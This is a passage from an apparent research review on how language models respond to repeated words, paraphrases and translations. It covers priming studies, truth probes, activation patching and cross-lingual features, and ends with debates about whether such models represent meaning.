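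Position is also a confound. All three texts begin with "The dog", so the first measurement comes from the second word, where the model has almost no context. Every later "dog" has more context, whatever the text is about. The experiment included no text in which "dog" first appeared late.

A similar test on brain responses illustrates how the effect of a passage's position can look like an effect of repetition. In *EurekaBench* (2026), which measures how well AI agents make scientific discoveries, an agent running Claude Fable 5.1 studied how the human brain processes spoken language. It compared responses to a paragraph presented three times in a row and to a new paragraph that followed. The average response was 0.10 to the first presentation, 0.31 to the second, 0.24 to the third and 0.17 to the new paragraph, so repetition had not suppressed it. The agent attributed the apparent suppression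 in an earlier run to where the passage fell in the recording, and advised comparing responses only with a control at the same times.

The Qwen3-4B experiment also covers only one word in one sentence. The 20 copies are all in a single text, so they are not independent observations, and the reliable trends in the table may not hold for other sentences.

The post also exists in two versions that don't match. One includes the paraphrase "That dog is barking nightly". The other has "That canine is barking nightly", which contains no "dog" to measure. Both carry a moderation notice citing the forum's rule against text that a language model wrote or heavily helped to write. These problems don't show that the measurements are wrong, and anyone can rerun them with the public code. For now, the experiment is best treated as a pilot. It suggests that layers respond differently to repetition, but it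 doesn't show that any of them follows meaning.

### One noun, up to 30 times

Wang found that as a noun is repeated more times, the probability a model assigns to it levels off immediately after the copies, but typically rises and then falls at the end of a new sentence. The main results for the new sentence come from tests of 13 open models with the opening "The word I keep thinking about is".

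To measure the fall, Wang calculated the following for each noun:

drop = (highest probability − probability after 30 copies) ÷ highest probability

The average drop ranged from 14 percent in SmolLM2-1.7B to 73 percent in Qwen2.5-14B, and it was reliably above zero in all 13 models. That consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because the drop can never be negative. The highest probability is taken over all the numbers of copies, including 30, so any unevenness in a curve produces a positive drop.

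The average curves are better evidence. Twelve of the 13 turned down before 30 copies. The pattern was less regular with Wang's four other sentence openings. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the average curve for each of the four was highest at 30 copies. Wang also tested four multilingual models in Spanish, Chinese, German and French, and 30 of the 42 average curves turned down.

One possible explanation is that an opening such as "I want to mention" makes a new word more likely. Wang therefore tried openings that the repeated word would correctly complete, such as "The word repeated above is". The average curve still turned downward in all four models tested.

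The copies are the same whether the measurement comes right after them or a sentence later, so neither the noun's form nor its meaning can explain why the two curves differ. The model seems to use the copies differently when continuing a run of identical words than when choosing a word for a new sentence. The later fall in probability is a rise in surprisal, the opposite of habituation. An experimenter who used 30 copies and measured one sentence later could see the response return without changing the stimulus.

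Wang then replaced the 30 copies with other words. These are the average probabilities in two of the four models, with the first number for the noun itself and the second for its synonyms combined:

| Words before the new sentence | Qwen2.5-7B | ModernBERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| 30 copies of the noun | 0.109, 0.003 | 0.260, 0.015 |
| 30 related words | 0.013, 0.164 | 0.031, 0.316 |
| 30 random nouns | 0.001, 0.003 | 0.001, 0.004 |
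| "table" 30 times | 0.000, 0.000 | 0.001, 0.001 |

Related words raised the probability of the synonyms far more than that of the noun. Wang concludes that activating a word's semantic field is separate from priming the word itself. But the related words came from a handmade list for each noun, and the synonyms seem to come from it too. Many of the synonyms had therefore probably just appeared in the text, and the model could have been copying them. If so, both large effects in the table come from repeating exact words.

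The noun's own probability is more informative about meaning, because the noun was not among the related words. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was about 13 times as high after related words as after random nouns. Whether this effect is large depends on the scale. Measured in probability, with random nouns as the unrelated condition, the transfer score is (0.013 − 0.001) ÷ (0.109 − 0.001), or 0.11. Converting the same averages to surprisal gives 10.0 bits after random nouns, 6.3 after related words and 3.2 after exact copies, for a score of about 0.55 (an approximation, because the surprisal of an average probability differs from the average surprisal). Experimenters should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results.

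Even the higher score would show transfer between related words, which is weaker than transfer between words with the same meaning.

### Lists and passages

Earlier work on models' memory also used exact repetition. In Armeni, Honey and Linzen (2022), in *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*, a short story introduces a list of up to 10 nouns. After a coffee break, the character reads a list again, and the second list is either the same, reordered or new. The measure is the surprisal of the second list as a percentage of the surprisal of the first, leaving out the first noun. These are the results for lists of 10 unrelated nouns:

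| Second list | GPT-2 | A similar transformer trained on less text |
|---|---|---|
| Same nouns, same order | 2% | 88% |
| Same nouns, new order | 58% | 92% |
| New nouns | 96% | 99% |

GPT-2 had evidently retained both the nouns and their order. Some of the rise after reordering is unavoidable, because even a model that retained every noun would be uncertain which of the remaining nouns came next if it couldn't predict the new order. That uncertainty adds about 2 bits per noun on average. The order of an arbitrary list carries little meaning, so the response to reordering is a response to form.

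The drop in surprisal on a repeated list depended on training and attention. In a transformer with random weights, surprisal on the second list stayed at 100 percent of its level on the first, even when the lists were identical. When Armeni and colleagues scrambled GPT-2's learned attention patterns, repeating a list of related nouns reduced surprisal only to 90 percent, compared with 3 percent in the intact model. Lengthening the text between the lists from 26 to 435 tokens made little difference to GPT-2's results.

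When a list came from a single category, such as birds, the new nouns came from a different one. A model that stored only the category would therefore assign the new nouns low probability, as would a model that stored the exact words. This matters most for the LSTM in the same experiments. It was insensitive to the order of the nouns and did better with lists from one category, so Armeni and colleagues concluded that it kept a semantic gist. If it did, "robin, sparrow" should also make "heron" more probable, but the experiments didn't test this.

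A follow-up study, *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak, 2024), traced how exact recall of words from the context developed as the Pythia models were trained. These models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The ability appeared suddenly, after about 1 percent of training. Around that point, the models retrieved concrete nouns such as "whisky" better than abstract ones such as "oneness". By the end of training, this advantage had faded in all but the two smallest models. Meaning may therefore have had some influence on exact recall early in training, but concrete nouns also occur in a narrower range of contexts, which could explain the difference.

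A model can also learn to suppress repeated words. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a task in which sensitivity to a repeated name at first pushes Pythia models towards the wrong answer. An attention head that suppresses the repeated name develops later in training. Surprisal may therefore reflect a balance between processes that favour a repeated word and processes that suppress it.

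Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023), in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, showed 100 people passages of 40 to 100 words, one word at a time, and repeated each passage up to three times. Participants occasionally had to type the next word. Their predictions improved modestly with each presentation, while GPT-2's were nearly perfect after one presentation.

For one passage, the correlation between human and model accuracy across words fell from 0.87 on the first presentation to 0.24 on the second and 0.05 on the third. Part of this fall was inevitable, because accuracy varies little from word to word when a model predicts almost every word correctly. But the model also predicted repeated passages more accurately than people did, and Vaidya and colleagues traced this difference to induction heads, which became prominent from layer 6 of 12. They biased attention in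 layer 6 towards recent words, which brought the model's accuracy on repeated passages closer to people's.

In a habituation test, a single exact repeat may already reduce a language model's surprisal to its minimum. A model's response to repetition is a poor proxy for a person's, even if their responses closely match on text that is new to both.

### Related words

The research closest to a test of meaning concerns semantic priming, in which people respond faster to "pilot" after "airplane" than after "table". Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, placed a single word before a sentence with a gap, such as "I want to become a ___". Their measure is

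facilitation = surprisal of target after unrelated word − surprisal of target after related word

This is the same as the numerator of the transfer score. The denominator is missing because no condition repeated the target itself.

A priming experiment on BERT used 2,112 sets of words from a large study of human priming and put each target in 11 sentences, which ranged from barely constraining the missing word to nearly determining it. BERT showed clear priming, but mainly in the least restrictive sentences. "Lock" can help a model predict "key" in "He lost the ___ yesterday", but "She opened the door using a ___" already gives most of the same information. In the most restrictive sentences, a related word often lowered the target's probability. A test with only one type of sentence could therefore find transfer, no effect or the reverse for the same pair of words, depending on the type chosen.

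Synonyms, antonyms and words from the same category were all among the strongest primes. Since antonyms such as "hot" and "cold" are closely related but opposite in meaning, this pattern suggests that BERT's predictions followed relatedness rather than shared meaning. Misra and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kassner and Schütze in which a related name outweighed the meaning of the sentence. BERT completed "Platonism is named after" with "Cicero" instead of "Plato" when "Cicero?" was added before it.

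Later models show a similar tendency in ordinary text. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reviews evidence that a word's surprisal is lower when it resembles the words before it. The correlation between similarity and surprisal was −0.48 in GPT-2 and −0.46 or −0.61 in GPT-3, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. According to the review, there is still no direct evidence that similarity itself affects the predictions. Misra and colleagues did show that changing one word changes the prediction, but their related words could have had this effect either because their meanings were similar or because they often appear together.

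### Shared grammar is not shared meaning

The largest body of evidence comes from studies of structural priming, in which one sentence makes another with the same grammar more probable. Researchers often present positive results as evidence of "abstract representations", which readers may mistake for evidence that the model follows meaning, since meaning is also abstract.

Sinclair and colleagues rule this out by using matching and mismatching primes that describe the same event. "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney" means the same as "A pilot bought an attorney a pie", and neither is related in meaning to the probe, "The professor sent the tea to the band". If the probe is more probable after the first prime, the cause can't be a difference in meaning. The matching prime shares the probe's grammatical form, so it belongs in the same cell as a surface lure, and a positive result shows transfer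 by form.

Meaning affected how strong the priming was. In GPT-2 Large, priming was generally stronger when the verbs or nouns in the prime and probe were related. Sinclair and colleagues also tried primes that were grammatical but nonsensical, such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate". With these primes, priming fell below zero for active and prepositional sentences, and shrank but stayed positive for passive and double-object ones. They conclude that the model's encoding of structure isn't fully independent of whether a sentence makes sense. The priming was still a response to grammar, though, and didn't track what the probe meant.

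In *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, word overlap was the strongest predictor of priming, particularly when the sentences shared verbs, prepositions or words such as "the". Similarity of meaning was a relatively weak predictor, and its effect was most consistent for nouns.

A 2026 experiment on generated text has the same difficulty. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair had seven models complete sentences after a prime. For example, after a prime that ended with someone giving a toy to a man, the model continued either "The student sent the" or "The man sent the". The second beginning, which they call coherent, led to more completions with the same construction as the prime. The increase was reliable in all seven models for double-object sentences and in six for prepositional ones.

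The coherent beginning also repeats the word "man", so the increase could come from the shared word, the connected story or both. Pucci and colleagues acknowledge that further work needs to separate these two effects. They also found that completions with the primed construction were closer in meaning to the prime, as measured by embeddings. But those completions shared more words with the prime, which by itself raises embedding similarity.

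### Priming across languages

When the prime and the probe are in different languages, they share few words. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, tested seven models on sentences from experiments with bilingual people. For each prime, they compared the probabilities of two versions of the same probe. In their invented example, after a prepositional prime, the prepositional version has a probability of 0.04 and the double-object version 0.01, so the prepositional share is 0.04 ÷ 0.05, or 80 percent. After a double-object prime, the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.02, so the share is 60 percent. The priming effect is the difference between the two shares, 20 percentage points.

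| Prime and probe | Construction | Models with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch to English | Giving | 6 of 7 |
| English to Dutch | Giving | 7 of 7 |
| Dutch to English | Possessive ("the boy's scarf") | 7 of 7 |
| Spanish to English | Active or passive | 4 of 7 |
| German to English | Giving | 1 of 7 |
| English to German | Giving | 2 of 7 |
| Greek to English | Active or passive | 5 of 7 |
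| Polish to English | Active or passive | 4 of 7 |

Michaelov and colleagues conclude that the models share abstract grammar across languages. The Greek result supports this, because the two models that showed no effect were the two not trained on Greek. However, both models did show priming from one Greek sentence to another. They had presumably not learned Greek grammar, so repeated letters and function words may be enough to produce priming within a language.

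The Dutch and Polish results are harder to interpret. Four of the seven models had no training in either language, according to the paper, yet all four showed priming from English to Dutch, and three of them showed it from Polish to English. The training data may have accidentally included some Dutch and Polish. Dutch also resembles English in many of its words and much of its word order, so the models could have relied on those similarities. Either way, changing the language does not guarantee that the form has changed completely.

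The primes and probes describe different events, so these experiments also test grammar rather than meaning. *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models* (2025) examines how this shared grammar develops. It argues that structural priming would be a more useful tool if it appeared only after a model had learned some non-trivial grammar.

Translations would test meaning, and one recent project has used them. Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, trained bilingual models with one of 15 languages as the first language and English as the second. They removed sentences that mixed languages, because mixed text is known to help models transfer between languages. The primes were direct translations into the first language, and seven of the 15 first languages don't use the Latin alphabet. A Russian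 or Thai translation of an English sentence keeps its meaning but shares almost none of its spelling, as the bottom left cell of the crossed design requires.

The score, though, measures grammar, since the models had to prefer a grammatical English sentence over an ungrammatical one that differs from it only slightly. If the translation makes the shared content easier to predict, it should help both versions about equally, so most of the effect of meaning cancels out. Priming helped or hindered the models depending on how similar the two languages were in grammar and how much of each the models had learned. Issam and colleagues disabled parts of the network and traced the influence of the first language to attention in the later layers.

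An experimenter could use the same models and materials to test meaning with a different score. They would measure the surprisal of one English sentence after its own translation, after the translation of an unrelated sentence, and after the translation of a sentence with the roles reversed.

### An experiment that crosses context and surface match

*When Context Misleads* (2026) comes closer than the priming studies to separating meaning from form. It concerns words such as "again" and "too", which imply something about what came before. For example, "Ann is eating an apple again" makes sense if Ann ate an apple earlier, but not if only Ben did. In the second case, the mention of Ben's apple is a distractor, because it resembles the sentence about Ann on the surface but doesn't supply the earlier event that "again" implies.

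The experiment independently varied whether the earlier text supported the critical word and whether a distractor matched it. Surprisal at that word was lowest when both were true, higher when only the text supported it, higher still when only the distractor matched, and highest when neither was true. Supportive text therefore lowered surprisal more than a matching distractor did. In terms of the crossed design, this resembles a response that follows meaning more than form but can still be misled by surface matches.

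The comparison is limited because a context that supports a word is different from an earlier sentence with the same meaning. In examples like the one about Ann, the fitting context also contains the critical word. The study also doesn't show which layers distinguish a fitting context from a distractor, because it measured predictions.

For each experiment, the table below lists the cells of the crossed design it covered and an additional trial that would bring it closer to a test of meaning.

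| Experiment | Cells filled | Trial to add |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B forum post | Exact repeat; same meaning, but always with "dog" | "A hound howls each evening" as the only prime, with "The dog sleeps every night" as the lure |
| Wang | Exact repeat; unrelated; related words in place of same meaning | Copies of "courgette", then the probability of "zucchini" |
| Armeni and colleagues | Exact repeat; same words in a new order; unrelated | New nouns from the same category |
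| Vaidya and colleagues | Exact repeat | A paraphrase of the passage |
| Misra and colleagues | Same meaning (synonyms); unrelated | The target itself as the prime |
| Sinclair and colleagues | Exact repeat; same grammar with a new meaning; unrelated | A paraphrase of the probe in a different construction |
| Michaelov and colleagues | Same grammar with a new meaning; unrelated | A translation of the probe |
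| Issam and colleagues | Same meaning in a new form | A translation with the roles reversed, scored by surprisal |
| *When Context Misleads* | Fitting context crossed with surface match | A fitting context that never uses the critical word |

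## Checking the result with probes and interventions

If habituation transfers from a sentence to its paraphrase, some part of the network responds similarly to both, but the test doesn't identify which part. Researchers can investigate this more directly by training a classifier to predict a meaning from the activations, or by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as expected if they represent that meaning.

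### Trained probes

A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict some property of the text from a network's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, fits a direction in activation space. If the probe predicts the property well on new examples, the activations carry information about it.

The weakness of probing is that the probe may work out the meaning itself. If the activations record only the words of a sentence, a powerful probe could learn to derive the meaning from those words, even if the network never learned to.

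In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) trained a transformer on 500,000 short programs for a robot that moves around a grid. Before each program, the training text showed five starting grids and the resulting grids, but never the states in between. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4 percent of new tasks. Jin and Rinard then trained probes on the model's activations as it wrote programs, to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle at each step.

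Jin and Rinard next changed what the instructions meant, without changing the programs or the activations. In one version, "turnRight" moved the robot forward and "move" turned it left. They trained new probes to predict where the robot would be under the new meanings. If the activations held only a list of instructions, the new meanings should have been about as easy to learn as the old ones. These are the probes' accuracies for the current state, in percent:

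| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One-layer network | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two-layer network | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe was most accurate with the original meanings, so the activations held more than a list. But changing all the meanings reduced the two-layer probe's accuracy by only half as much as the one-layer probe's, probably because a stronger probe can do more of the interpreting itself. The highest score in the table is therefore not the best evidence about the model.

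A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use, like the error signal that Zhou and colleagues found in the activations after a prime. Only an intervention can show that the model uses what the probe finds.

### Form and meaning, layer by layer

*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) describes linear probes trained on every layer of six models, using pairs of sentences that differ in one word. The probes for form had to distinguish "Mice are hurting a waiter" from "Mice was hurting a waiter", and the probes for meaning had to distinguish "Helmet can absorb shocks" from "Cap can absorb shocks".

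To correct for probes that exploit quirks of the dataset, they also trained a probe on random numbers, with each sentence keeping the same numbers throughout:

corrected score = probe's score × (1 + (0.5 − score on random numbers) ÷ 0.5)

A probe that scores 0.9 on the activations and 0.6 on random numbers gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

Scores for form were higher than scores for meaning in all six models, and they levelled off in earlier layers. In English, Chinese and German, scores for meaning also tended to be higher where scores for form were higher. He et al. suggest that the models' grasp of meaning may depend on form.

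Three languages are a small sample for such a correlation, and a model with less training in a language may be worse at both tasks for that reason alone. The meaning task also tests general knowledge, so a network could represent "Cap can absorb shocks" accurately and still be wrong about caps. The results therefore don't predict whether habituation would transfer to a paraphrase.

These results support measuring activations as well as output. On syntax, the probes scored 97 percent in the last layer, but the models scored 56.1 percent when asked which sentence was better English.

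*Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) is more relevant to the question of who sued whom, because its probes decode relations. Probes trained on tightly controlled sentences about object locations also worked on more natural sentences and in several languages, with results well above chance and above those from an untrained network. Pushing activations along the probes' directions changed the model's predictions, most strongly in the middle layers.

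### Probes for truth

Whether a statement is true usually can't be read from its wording, so a direction in a network's activations that separates true statements from false ones would be good evidence that the network represents more than surface form. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported such directions in 2023. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their results with those of a classifier given only the wording. After training on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, the classifier scored 0.49, about chance, on statements about Spanish translations. Marks and Tegmark's probes, trained and tested the same way, scored 0.97 in models with 13 and 70 billion parameters.

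A harder test resembles a surface lure. The probe was trained only on statements that one number was larger than another, then tested on statements that used "smaller" instead. Swapping that word reverses a statement's truth, so the wording classifier was wrong every time. The probe scored 0.07 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 in the larger model. The smaller model's probe had apparently learned something tied to the word "larger", although the same kind of probe did very well when trained on both words.

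Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) present the strongest contrary evidence in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They altered true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, the inverted word order of the film character Yoda, negation, and translation into French and Spanish. They then trained new probes on each altered set. Retraining matters because a probe trained on ordinary text might fail on altered text even if the network still separates true from false there.

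AUC is the chance that a probe gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was at least 0.96 for simple statements in their original wording. It fell as typos and changes to punctuation and word order made the text less predictable. Translation lowered it even more, although the translated text was no less predictable on average. AUC fell at similar rates in most of the ten models. It fell most steeply in the largest, Llama 3.1 70B, so size did not obviously help.

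Some of this decline may come from changes in meaning rather than form. A typo in a name can make it unclear which fact a statement concerns, and the machine translations may have changed some meanings. The exact rates of decline are also uncertain, because the paper gives slopes of −1.76 and −0.53 for what appears to be the same model, probe and dataset.

The model may not have taken "not" into account, even though negation had no effect on AUC. The new probe learned only from negated statements, so it could have detected whether the *original* fact was true and reversed the answer.

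A direction can also fail on ordinary paraphrases. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) looked for a direction for honesty in five models. The AUC was at least 0.9997 on questions in their original wording, but between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases of 106 other questions, where chance is 0.5. Replacing individual words lowered the AUC about as much as restructuring the sentence.

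But a failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes probes that failed even though a linear probe could still recover the truth from the activations. They failed because of their training examples. If a model always complies with its instructions in those examples, they don't determine whether the probe learns to track the truth or the answer the model was told to give. It also matters where in the text the probe is applied. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that earlier research found signals of truthfulness concentrated in the exact tokens of an answer.

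### Moving activations between texts

Activation patching tests what an activation does by copying it from the model's run on one text into its run on another, as Feucht and colleagues did with the outputs of concept heads. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used patching in *Separating Tongue from Thought* to test whether Llama 2 7B represents a concept separately from the language that expresses it.

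One prompt asked for a German word, such as the word for "book", in Italian. The other asked for a French word, such as the word for "lemon", in Chinese. Dumas and colleagues copied the activations at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time, for 200 pairs of prompts:

| Layer copied | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
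| 17 to 31 | "Book" in Italian |

In the middle range, the copied activations already specified the output language but not yet the concept, so the model produced the Italian word for "lemon", the concept from the second prompt. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) reports the same order in Gemma 3 4B. But Dumas and colleagues mention an experiment on recalling facts in which the concept came first.

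These results leave two possibilities. The model may have one representation of "book" for all languages, or a separate one for each language and a way to convert between them. Suppose the first is right, and the activations for a word in language *i* are the sum of a part for the concept and a part for the language:

*zᵢ* = *z*(concept) + *z*(language *i*)

Averaging a concept's activations over several languages should preserve the concept if the languages share a representation of it, and garble it if each language has its own. Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for the same concept in German, Dutch, Chinese, Russian and Spanish, then replaced the activations for a French word with the average. The model still translated the concept into Chinese, and with a higher probability than when the activations came from one language. Averaging over different prompts in the same two languages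 brought no such gain. Five other models also improved with the average across languages.

The model could also write a definition from the averaged activations about as well as it could from the word itself. The same representation therefore worked for two tasks, which a similarity score could not have shown.

The result counts against completely separate representations, but each language could still add language-specific information to a shared core. The concepts were also simple, mostly nouns that are easy to picture. A network could represent "lawyer" and "doctor" similarly across languages but fail to preserve who sued whom.

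### Features that respond in several languages

Patching moves everything in an activation at once, but sparse autoencoders and similar tools let researchers change single features. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) uses one such tool to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese.

The researchers traced which features contributed to each answer and discarded those with little influence. Of the 27 features they classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 of those remained in all three after pruning. The other 10 were active in every language but had little influence on at least one answer.

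Interventions gave better evidence. The researchers suppressed the features for "antonym" and put in features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym in whichever language the prompt used. Putting in features for "hot" made it give the opposite of "hot", and exchanging the language features changed the language of the answer. But the "synonym" features had to be about four times as active as in their original prompt before the answer changed, and the demonstration set them to six times that activity. At such strengths, the features may be overriding a process that normally involves much more than these features.

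The study also compared the features activated by whole paragraphs and by their translations. Paragraphs shared more features with their translations than with unrelated paragraphs, and the overlap was greatest in the middle layers. According to Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did.

Later, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, noticed that the overlap grew with the length of the text. Features unrelated to meaning might have been responsible, so they compared single sentences. The last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs shared more features than the first sentences did, while for unrelated paragraphs the last sentences shared *fewer*. Jermyn and Gurnee take this as evidence that the model's understanding becomes richer as it reads. It could also reflect the topic, which becomes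 clearer as a paragraph goes on, making matching texts more alike and unrelated ones less so. (They present the work as preliminary.)

A feature that is active in several languages may have nothing to do with meaning. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined the features that six languages shared most consistently just before the answer to a problem. Several responded to the full stop or colon before the answer, and one to "is", "ist" or "es". Interventions can also transfer between languages for grammatical reasons. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) located syntactic mechanisms, such as those for subject-verb agreement, in one language and found that they also worked in others, across 15 languages and four models.

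Feature labels can also mislead, since a feature labelled "lawsuits" may be specific to lawsuits in English. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, compared the same content in different languages, scripts and wordings. The sets of active features overlapped by 0.39 on average, against 0.13 for a random baseline. But features whose automatically written labels described a meaning missed that meaning up to four times as often in Serbian as in English, and more often in Cyrillic than in Latin script.

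### A shared space for meaning

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* explains the similarity between translations in the middle layers by proposing that a model maps different kinds of input into one space there, processes them, and converts the result back at the end. Arithmetic gave a neater test than translation. "5+3" was more similar to "two plus six" than to expressions with a different value, although the two sums use different numbers.

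The study also included a close equivalent of the surface lure. It paired sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with a logical notation that labels the seller, the recipient and the thing sold. The lure swapped the two names, so it contained the same words but described a different sale. Most of the models still represented the sentence as more similar to the correct notation. BLOOM, an older model, did little better than chance even though it had shown the usual similarity between translations, so that similarity alone was evidently too easy a test.

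Interventions showed that the models use this space. Given a sum such as "4=1+", the model normally continues with "3". The researchers added the difference between the activations for "two" and "three", both taken from English sentences. In over 90 percent of cases at the best setting, the model wrote the smaller number and then added another to make the sum correct, as in "4=1+2+1". It therefore adjusted what it wrote next to fit the altered number.

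A model might represent translations similarly because it was trained mostly on English and uses English as its internal language. But *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) retrained models on different mixtures of languages and found shared circuits even when no language dominated. *LASA* (2026) looks for the layer where grouping by meaning most exceeds grouping by language. Grouping by meaning rises and then falls through the network, while grouping by language falls and then rises. A sound habituation test might therefore find the most transfer between translations in the middle layers and much less near the output.

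### What a habituation test adds

A probe tests for the distinction that its labels define. If the experimenter labels sentences by who sued whom, a successful probe shows that the activations contain enough information to sort them that way, whether or not the network does so. A habituation test needs no trained classifier. It uses a response from the network's own processing to measure what the network treats as new, just as the infants' sucking measured what they treated as new.

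People still have to decide which sentences are paraphrases, so the choice of stimuli depends on human judgement. If researchers measure the response as activity along a direction fitted to labelled examples, the test has the same problems as a probe. Measuring surprisal or features found without labels avoids those problems.

Transfer of habituation can show that a network treats two sentences alike, but not which part of the activations is responsible. Ruling out topic or shared words as the explanation takes a series of controls, whereas an intervention can test a particular explanation directly.

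### Combining the methods

*Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) offers a starting point. It splits a sentence's activations into a part that stays the same across paraphrases and a remainder. It then replaces the first part with the corresponding part from another sentence:

new activations = old activations + *α* × (stable part of other sentence − stable part of old sentence)

where *α* sets the strength of the change. When the other sentence was a paraphrase, the model's predictions barely changed. When it had a different meaning, they changed much more.

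The first result partly follows from the method. If the method has found a part that paraphrases share, exchanging that part between paraphrases replaces it with a near-copy. The second result is more informative, but a large change in the output isn't necessarily the right change. A habituation test can supply a specific prediction about what should change.

Suppose a feature seems to respond when a lawyer sues a doctor. An experimenter could test its role as follows:

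1. Choose the feature with one set of sentences. It should be active for the original sentence and its paraphrase, and inactive when the doctor does the suing.
2. Run the habituation test on new sentences, without changing the network.
3. Remove the feature while the network processes the prime, and repeat the test. Changing only the prime leaves the network's processing of the probe itself intact.
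4. Remove an unrelated feature of similar strength, as a control for general damage.
5. Exchange the feature's values between the paraphrase and its role-reversed version.

The last step is the most demanding. Damage can make transfer disappear, but it is unlikely to move it to the other sentence. These invented numbers show what a clear success would look like, with "The lawyer sued the doctor" as the probe throughout:

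| | Unrelated prime | Exact repeat | Paraphrase | Reversed paraphrase | Paraphrase score | Reversed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No change** | 10.0 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 9.1 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| **Feature removed** | 10.1 | 4.3 | 8.9 | 9.2 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| **Other feature removed** | 10.0 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.1 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| **Feature exchanged** | 10.0 | 4.0 | 8.8 | 5.2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Exact repetition still works after the feature is removed because the network can copy the words another way, as Llama 2 did when Feucht and colleagues disabled its concept heads. If exact repetition also stopped working, the experimenter couldn't tell whether the network had lost the meaning or its memory of the prime.

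If transfer survives the removal, the feature may still matter, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. Attention can also read the prime at many layers, so a change at one layer may come too late or be undone. To deal with this, Dumas and colleagues replaced the word's activations at one layer and every later layer.

Nobody seems to have run this procedure yet. The methods it combines all exist, but finding a feature for a whole event may be much harder than finding one for "small" or "lawyer".

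### Does treating two sentences alike mean representing what they say?

Even if the procedure succeeds, whether the network *represents* the lawsuit depends on what representation requires. That question is disputed, much like the question of whether vervet monkeys connect an alarm call with a predator or only with a response.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defends the view that some of these models' behaviour depends on representations. Yetman gives four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent something:

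- The state carries information about it.
- The system can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly in relation to it, despite small changes in circumstances.
- The state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

The first condition is easy to meet. A state carries information about something if knowing the state reduces uncertainty about it:

*I*(*X*, *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*)

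*H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about *X*, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once *Y* is known. If the lawyer sues in half of the sentences, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether the lawyer sues. A feature that is active in exactly those sentences removes all of it. But almost everything carries information about something. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it. Someone who uses the map to find a street doesn't use that information, so the map doesn't represent the ink for them.

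Transfer across many paraphrases would count towards the first and third conditions, and the exchange of features towards the second and fourth. By this standard, the combined procedure could provide good evidence that the feature represents something. The findings of Haller and colleagues are a reason to check robustness as well, since a feature that stops working after a few typos would be a poor candidate. Yetman leaves open whether models represent the wider world or only features of text.

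A sceptic can cite Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn meaning. On this view, transfer from "zucchini" to "courgette" would be real, but it would follow patterns of word use and have nothing to do with the vegetable.

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, draws a related distinction between statistical encodings and representations in a more demanding sense. A statistical encoding compresses regularities in data, and the system uses it according to its position among those regularities. A representation in Wu's sense is directed at something, the system uses it in ways that depend on what it is about, and it can be wrong in a way that counts as failure for the system itself. Complexity alone doesn't give a statistical encoding these properties. Wu argues that it isn't clear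 language models have made the transition to such representations, but doesn't claim to show that they lack them.

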